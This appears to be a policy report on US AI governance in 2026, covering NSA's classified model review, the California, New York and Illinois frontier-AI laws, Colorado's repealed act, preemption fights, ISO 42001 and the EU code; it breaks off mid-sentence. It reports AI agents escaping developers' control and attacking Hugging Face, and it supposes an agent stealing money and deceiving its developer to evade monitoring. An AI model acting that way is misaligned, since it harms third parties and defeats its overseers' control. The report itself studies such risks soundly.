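The new memorandum, NSPM-11, requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate lawfully (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It has no comparable list of prohibited or high-impact uses, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the change. The memorandum directs two government bodies to write a new policy on governing AI in national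 security systems (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*), but they do not seem to have published one yet. It also orders an updated directive on autonomous weapons and forbids companies to disable or modify, without approval, any AI system that American forces depend on. That ban addresses one of the government's main worries about Anthropic.

The intelligence community's AI Ethics Framework of 2020 is guidance for the agencies' own employees on considering a system's purpose, biases, testing and transparency. Outsiders have trouble checking whether anyone follows it. The ACLU sued to obtain NSA documents on AI, and the ACLU of Florida complained that the government had released none of them, even in redacted form.

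NSA's public security advice is more useful to a private company. In April 2024 its AI Security Center and several partner agencies published a guide to deploying AI systems securely, with recommendations to protect model weights, check models for tampering before installing them, and log their inputs and outputs. A guide to protecting training data followed in May 2025. NSA also joined the FBI and CISA in a September 2026 advisory on Chinese companies' *distillation* of American models, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs.

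Little published evidence shows that private firms cite any of these texts in contracts or insurance forms. This is unsurprising for the 2024 framework, which covers decisions few companies face, such as whether to use nuclear weapons, and which lasted less than 20 months. The practical advice in NSA's guides could suit almost any company, but NSA cannot require ordinary businesses such as supermarkets to follow it. Some security managers may have copied parts of it without citing the source.

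### Does a standard need a public text?

A customer can't write a secret threshold into a contract, and an auditor without a security clearance can't check it. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would be covered, and that the criteria would not go through public comment, as federal standards usually do. Protect Democracy added that courts can't review a rule they can't identify, and that a company left off the list of trusted partners can't know why.

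In the 1980s, NSA also wrote the criteria and graded the products, but it published the criteria in the Orange Book. Microsoft could therefore design Windows NT to earn a C2 rating, and customers could look up what the rating meant. A developer can't design a model to satisfy a classified test, and it might not want to advertise the result, since "covered" means the model could be dangerous.

However, a test can be secret and still influence buyers. FedScoop reported that DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with NIST's testing center, has private questions but public results. A federal agency can rely on a cloud service's FedRAMP authorization without repeating the tests behind it. Classified cyber tests could work similarly. If NSA published a list of models that had completed its review, a hospital could require its supplier to use a model from that list.

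Even then, the hospital would learn only that the government had examined a model with strong hacking abilities. It would still want to know whether the safeguards prevent a stranger from using those abilities against its computers. The government would also need to publish a judgment about the safeguards, which the order doesn't require it to make.

The objection is therefore persuasive against this program, which publishes neither its rules nor its results, but weaker against secret tests in general. There are good reasons to hide test questions, but they don't explain why the government has withheld an unclassified description of the procedure. The White House did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons.

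### Can NSA rely on a few developers?

A standard for frontier models may work even if only a few developers follow it. If three or four developers strengthen their models after a government review, the banks and hospitals that rent those models get the improvement without having to read the standard. A developer can sell the Pentagon a separate version of a model, but the review is harder to confine to government customers, because an early review has to cover the model before everyone else gets it.

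Events in June suggest the government can influence these developers. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control office sent Anthropic a directive about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the dispute was partly about a perceived jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security, and the office lifted the controls on June 30.

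Other large developers cooperated before the framework existed. Forlini reported that OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google said on July 21 it had provided early access to a cybersecurity model. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta to join them in submitting models for review.

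In the decision rule, a worldwide suspension makes L very large, because a developer that loses two weeks of sales may lose customers to a competitor for much longer. A 30-day review of a model that isn't yet on sale may seem a small burden by comparison, even if the developer thinks another suspension unlikely. But the directive came from export-control law, and the order expressly avoids compulsion. The NSA's voluntary program may therefore owe much of its influence to the Commerce Department, which also contains NIST. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the Anthropic episode affects industry compliance.

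Courts could add to the pressure. Ropes & Gray noted that voluntary programs with broad participation tend to become "de facto standards of care". A lawyer suing a developer after a cyberattack could ask, even without knowing the classified threshold, why the developer had not submitted its model when its competitors had. But a developer that had taken part could prove only its participation, unless the government let it disclose the findings.

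This influence is mostly limited to the companies that make frontier models. It gives a bank no reason to test the customer service agent it builds with one of those models, or to decide who may switch the agent off. Users of open-weight models get no benefit from the review.

Secrecy also limits what developers can learn from each other. On August 26, about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page report on it. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. OpenAI described planned changes that any other developer could copy, such as isolated test environments and less internet access. If NSA found the same weakness in a confidential review, perhaps only the developer under review would fix it.

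NSA also has an interest in these models as a user. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it has tried Anthropic's Mythos both to test American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants a model with strong hacking abilities may be a good judge of those abilities, but it may also be less eager for the developer to remove them.

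The Federation of American Scientists proposed a compromise that would keep the benchmarks classified. Government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the evaluations, so that NSA would no longer both set the standard and verify its own work. After consulting NSA and CISA, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The outside check would take time and money, though the centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

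The published criteria could spread further than anything in the current program. A water utility that wanted early access to a model would know what security it needed and have a reason to adopt it. The National Institutes of Health already uses access to genetic data in much the same way, to get researchers with no defense contracts to follow SP 800-171.

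## Are state AI laws becoming the national rule?

California adopted a public threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) eight months before President Trump gave NSA its classified one. The act took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed close copies. State laws on businesses that merely use AI have fared worse. Colorado passed the broadest one in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect.

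### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle risk. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. He had vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024, objecting that it set strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

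AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. It would take 25,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, about 116 days to reach that threshold. The heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

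The law is about *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A large developer must:

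- publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights.
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and their results
- send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
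- report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury
- make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework.

The duty on internal use fills a gap in the federal program, which counts its review period back from a planned release. But California keeps those summaries and the incident reports confidential.

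Like NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, SB 53 sets no pass mark. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds. However, a large developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to collect. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and publish basic information, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

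The definition of an incident is narrow. A model escaping control counts if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk. If an AI agent stole $40 million from a bank and hurt no one, the developer would probably have nothing to report. The developer might have to report the theft if the model had also deceived it to evade monitoring, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

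SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who notices a weak safeguard while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which still protects employees who report violations.

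### How New York and Illinois copied it

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The June version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendments removed the ban. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

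Much of the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53 nearly word for word, including the compute and revenue thresholds and the four kinds of critical incident. It also contains what looks like a leftover cross-reference, which suggests that New York copied the text rather than reaching the same rules independently. SB 53 exempts summaries of internal risks from public records requests and cites its transparency section, which contains the duty to provide them. New York moved that duty to its reporting section, but its exemption still cites the transparency section.

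Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines California's whistleblower section with New York's reporting deadline and penalties, and adds an annual audit. All three states use the same thresholds and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
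|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
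| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Filing of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's new office can write further rules, a difference from California's law that Pozza, Scott and White list in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The three laws could therefore become less alike without another vote by New York's legislature.

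For now the differences are easy to manage. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours of first having reason to believe it happened will meet all three laws' ordinary deadlines. The Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then publishes a redacted copy. The audit is a stronger check than anything in the other two laws, but it mostly tests whether the developer followed its own framework.

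Illinois will need qualified AI auditors by 2028, and California is trying to organize that profession. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that set criteria for independent verification organizations and create a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

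### Which states might be next

Massachusetts is the nearest candidate. In July 2026, its Senate passed a provision that would require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill omits it, and the two chambers have been negotiating since July 30. The bill dies if they don't agree by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a Michigan bill among those that would require developers to publish safety frameworks.

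The three states with laws all have Democratic governors and legislatures, so the laws have spread along party lines so far. In February 2026 the White House opposed a transparency bill by a Republican legislator in Utah, and the bill failed. Breach notification laws faced no such federal opposition when they spread.

They also had no sponsor like OpenAI, which in 2025 asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws and now promotes what it calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), urged states to pass matching laws until they amount to a de facto national standard. Lehane wanted states to limit these laws to safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

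A company that already meets a rule can gain if its competitors have to meet it too, as German carmakers did with emission limits. OpenAI's support has probably made these laws easier to pass, but it may also make stricter ones harder. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported that OpenAI warned of confusion when Massachusetts lawmakers proposed what would be the most stringent state safeguards. The version of these laws that spreads may be the one the largest regulated company finds tolerable.

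### Do developers follow the rules nationwide?

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard for frontier developers, and that federal legislation is unlikely in the near term. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty.

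The decision rule supports that view. People in Texas can read a framework posted online in California, and the safeguards it describes apply to the same model everyone uses. A developer would save almost nothing by running a second, less careful safety process for the other 47 states. The California effect is therefore stronger for AI safety frameworks than it was for privacy policies.

Whistleblower protection is easier to confine to particular states. A developer could give full protections to staff in California and Illinois and weaker ones to staff in New York. There seems to be no published evidence on whether any developer does this.

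It's harder to tell how much SB 53 changed what developers do, because it mostly requires what they had already promised. California's legislators wrote in the act that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, though not all of them reported enough. Sixteen companies had promised such frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and some also prepare them for the EU's code of practice.

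Developers have a reason to promise less in documents that a state can enforce. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" to satisfy it and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A company can then set ambitious goals in the voluntary document without risking a fine for missing them, but readers have to know which document is enforceable.

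In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this and said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act independently over long periods. Without SB 53, only OpenAI's reputation would have been at stake, but the law meant the attorney general could have asked a court to decide what the framework's wording meant. No such case seems to have followed.

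California's first annual summary of incident reports is due on January 1, 2027. It will combine the reports and remove names, so it may show how many incidents developers reported but not which developers are careful. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law, Ziosi (2026) argues that California still needs stronger evaluation and assessment and must ensure that it gets enough information on serious incidents.

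### The suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and its wider safety practices. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety and security.

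OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both far older than frontier AI. Neither news report mentions a claim under SB 53. One likely reason is SB 53's definition of an incident. The attack killed no one and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion in damage, so the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, and that they did so outside an evaluation designed to produce such deception.

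The two older laws also offer more remedies than SB 53, which provides for fines. Under them, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, return money and surrender profits, and to fine each defendant $2,500 for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Fines for 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but the total could be far larger if a court counted each misled customer as a violation.

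If a judge ordered OpenAI to isolate its test systems, the change would apply to everyone, since the company can't test a model separately for Californians. Other states could bring similar cases without passing an AI law, because every state has a statute against deceptive business practices. But the court has not ruled on the claims, and a settlement might bind only OpenAI.

### Colorado's retreat

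Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI that plays a substantial part in *consequential decisions*, such as who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people of different races, sexes, ages and so on. Most businesses using such a system also had to run a risk management program, assess the system's effects every year, and let people appeal a decision.

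In August 2025 the state postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, without changing the duties, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US State Laws*. In March 2026 a working group proposed replacing the act with a disclosure law (AI Law Wiki).

The following month xAI sued to block the act, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to change its model Grok's output. The Justice Department then intervened on xAI's side. It argued that the act was itself discriminatory because its definition of discrimination exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

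In May 2026 the legislature repealed the act and passed a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the 2024 act, a landlord who uses software to screen tenants might have had to assess it for bias every year. The new act instead requires the landlord to tell applicants about the software, explain a rejection, and give them a chance to correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

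The lawsuit probably strengthened the case for repeal, but it can't have been the only cause, since the working group made its proposal before the lawsuit. Businesses had complained about the cost from the beginning, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the 2024 act.

The act didn't spread much before its repeal either. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, but the governor vetoed it. A Texas legislator introduced a comprehensive bill that would have been among the country's most restrictive (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*). The legislator then replaced it with a much milder one.

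The contrast between SB 53 and Colorado's AI act fits the conditions under which a state law spreads nationally. SB 53 binds a few rich companies, most of them based in California, that were already doing much of what it requires. Colorado's act would have bound thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, each with its own software and legal bills. They could also have followed it only in Colorado, because a national lender, for example, knows which applicants live there.

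### Texas and the legal force of NIST's old text

The milder Texas bill became the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, violate constitutional rights, discriminate unlawfully, or produce certain sexual material. Worse results for one group are not enough on their own to prove intent to discriminate. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A violation that the company can't fix carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

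One of several defenses in the Texas act protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided that it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. NIST wrote the profile in 2024 as voluntary advice, but following it can now help a company avoid owing Texas money. But a company that finds the violation through testing or a complaint can use the act's other defenses without following the profile.

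Texas legislators tied the defense to the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, so NIST can change a Texas legal standard without a vote by the state legislature. The profile now lists harmful bias and information integrity among the risks of generative AI. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from the underlying framework. If NIST made the same changes to the profile, a company might be able to keep its legal protection while checking for fewer problems.

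Colorado's 2024 act judged a company's risk management program partly against the AI RMF and offered a defense to companies that followed the framework and corrected violations they found. Both provisions ended when the act was repealed. The framework has a smaller role in Montana, where a 2025 "right to compute" law requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The policy must take account of the AI RMF or a similar standard.

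| Text | Which NIST document | What following it does |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | Latest generative AI profile | Supports one defense, for violations found by internal review |
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Latest AI RMF | Would have supported a defense for corrected violations |
| Montana's compute law | Latest AI RMF | Helps show that a required policy is reasonable |
| Insurance regulators' bulletin | AI RMF 1.0 | Gives an insurer an accepted basis for its AI program |

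These laws make NIST's delay matter more to companies than it would if the framework were only advice. They also keep the 2023 and 2024 texts in use, because a company that wants the Texas defense today can't wait for the revision. There seems to be no published case of a company using that defense.

### The insurance bulletin

Insurance regulators have had more success than Colorado with rules for companies that use AI. About two dozen states and the District of Columbia have adopted the insurance commissioners' 2023 model bulletin on AI. A few other states, including New York and Colorado, have their own rules on AI in insurance.

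The bulletin spread quickly partly because a commissioner can issue it without a new statute, to explain how existing laws against unfair insurance practices apply to AI. If a health insurer uses a model to flag claims for denial, the state's examiners can ask the insurer for its written AI program, the model's test results and the vendor contract. The insurer needs a license from the same regulator, so it has a strong reason to answer. In 2026 a dozen states began testing a shared set of questions for such examinations.

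The bulletin cites version 1.0 of the AI RMF as one basis for an insurer's program, so the citation won't automatically change if NIST revises the framework. An insurer that operates in 30 states will probably write one program for all of them, including states that haven't issued the bulletin. The bulletin's influence has spread within one licensed industry, as SR 11-7's did in banking, and there is no good evidence that it has reached companies outside insurance.

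### Can Washington override the states?

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States that kept them could lose some broadband money. The order criticized Colorado's act by name. It also called for a bill to preempt state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

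An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that California's and New York's requirements still fully applied. Six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

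The federal government might argue in court that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. A free speech challenge may be a bigger threat to SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate certain content, and a developer could argue that SB 53 also compels it to speak. California would reply that disclosing facts about a product's dangers is more like printing a warning label than stating an opinion.

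Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year.

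Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger deal that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of that month, Congress looked unlikely to pass any major AI law before the November elections (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026), and it does not seem to have passed one since.

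Supporters of preemption say companies could face 50 sets of safety standards and reporting rules, which would raise costs and slow investment. They also say that small companies can least afford the lawyers, and that one large state shouldn't decide policy for the rest. Lehane argued that no state can match the federal government's expertise or its access to classified information.

Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has had years to act, and that an override without a federal replacement would leave no rule at all. They also point out that states can try different approaches and learn from the results. The Carnegie study similarly describes California's law as an experiment that can supply evidence for federal policy.

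The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak for frontier safety and stronger elsewhere. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) observes that the three frontier laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement. These laws also mostly don't affect small companies. But they are a tiny share of the thousands of state AI bills. An employer that hires in Colorado, Texas and Illinois faces three quite different laws on AI in hiring.

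The states have prepared for a federal rule. California and New York can let a developer follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own if the federal standard is at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois's engrossed bill would allow a federal substitute for the whole act, but only if the substitute also requires independent audits.

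Preemption would not necessarily end the practices that the states have spread. The House draft would preserve the disclosure of catastrophic risks and have developers audited more often than Illinois will. State insurance rules are better protected than the rest, because a 1945 law generally shields them from federal statutes that don't specifically concern insurance. California's suit against OpenAI might also survive, since it relies on laws that don't target AI. If Congress overrode the frontier laws without replacing them, the largest developers would probably keep publishing frameworks, as they did before 2026, but no state could fine them for ignoring those frameworks.

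## Could the default come from companies, insurers or abroad?

California was able to require developers to publish safety frameworks because the largest developers had already written them. Other texts from outside American government could become law the same way, or firms could follow them in place of a government rule.

| Text | Main requirement | Who has accepted it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
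| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing AI, which outsiders can audit | Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and others; no published total | Customers |
| EU code of practice | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports for the most capable models | Most large Western developers, but not Meta | EU law, with fines |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Whatever each developer wrote | Most frontier developers | California law, and from 2027 New York and Illinois law |
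| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies | No formal penalty |
| Insurance terms | Varies; some policies just exclude AI | Unknown | Higher premiums, or refusal to pay a claim |

### ISO/IEC 42001

Two international standards organizations, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, which KPMG (2025) describes as the policies, processes and controls that govern how an organization builds and uses AI. The standard has ten clauses and an annex of controls, according to DQS, which sells certification. The controls include ones for data quality, event logs and ways for staff to report concerns. A company decides which controls apply to it and has to justify leaving any out.

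An auditor first reads the company's policies and risk assessments, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow them. The auditor returns for a shorter check each year and repeats the full audit after three years. If a company running clinics used AI to sort patients' messages, the auditor would ask who was responsible for the tool, how staff had tested it, and what they did after it missed an urgent message. The auditor would not decide how many missed messages were too many, because the standard, like NIST's AI RMF, sets no pass mark.

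Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's to January 2025 and says IBM's Granite models, the software company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport followed. The earliest certificates were issued before ISO published its rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025 (ISO, 2025).

Nobody seems to have published a count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which summarizes a worldwide count, lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and 676,232 for ISO 14001, the environmental standard, but does not include ISO/IEC 42001. Research suggests that voluntary environmental codes typically do little to improve their members' environmental performance, so a large number of AI certificates would not prove much.

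Companies seem to seek certification mainly to reassure customers. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* notes that certification is less common among organizations that use AI only internally. KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own certificate in August and said the process had given it experience to share with clients. So the standard will probably spread faster among companies that sell AI than among the hospitals and employers that use it.

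ISO/IEC 42001 could also replace NIST's framework in state laws if legislatures lose patience with NIST's revision. Colorado's repealed 2024 act named both, and the Texas and Montana laws accept alternatives to the NIST text. But ISO charges for its standards, so a small business or an injured person's lawyer would have to buy the text to find out what it requires.

### The EU's code of practice

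The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and the general-purpose models behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all such models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

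Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that says in advance how much risk it will accept. It then assesses at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer reports the results to the EU's AI Office and usually has to bring in outside evaluators. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within 15 days for some other harms.

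By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act.

A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show its compliance some other way. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Fines on developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

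For these few developers, the code comes close to replacing an American rule. As with SB 53, they would save little by running a separate process for other markets, so the code is a good candidate for the Brussels effect. But much of what a developer sends the AI Office is confidential, so American customers can't use it to choose a model. American legislators also seem unlikely to cite the code by name while the federal government campaigns against foreign AI regulation, though the state frontier laws already require some of the same things.

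### Europe's late standards

The AI Act's rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, depend on technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they adopted that October to finish by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the bodies would skip the usual final vote and save the remaining comments for the next version.

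Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published a law postponing them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in a recital that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring or credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
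| Part of a regulated product, such as a toy or medical device | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were finished. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final law dropped that link, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready. The standards bodies can't delay the law again just by being late, but companies may have to comply without finished standards to guide them.

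The first of the standards, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers the *quality management system* that a provider of high-risk AI must have, meaning its procedures for designing, documenting and maintaining its products. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations, lists it as in force since October 14. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), says the standard "changes everything" but also calls it one of the first building blocks in a set that will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging as well.

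Europe's experience suggests that giving standards legal force makes delays more visible but doesn't prevent them. When CEN and CENELEC fell behind, legislators had to move a deadline and explain why. No federal deadline depends on NIST's revision of the AI RMF, so Congress has had no comparable reason to act, and firms still cite the 2023 text.

American firms can't easily borrow the European text in the meantime. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that EN 18286 is a "home-grown" European standard intended to satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany may well use it, and might keep one set of procedures for both countries, but a company with no European business has little reason to read it.

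### Developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each, the developer names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards for models that have them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

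A developer can also loosen its own framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision under which it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since a careful company might otherwise lose customers without making anyone safer. But if every developer had the same provision, one careless release could weaken all the frameworks. Under SB 53 a large developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

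These frameworks are the clearest example of a privately written text that governments later used. They are much less useful to a business that only uses AI, because it has little need for a threshold on biological weapons.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

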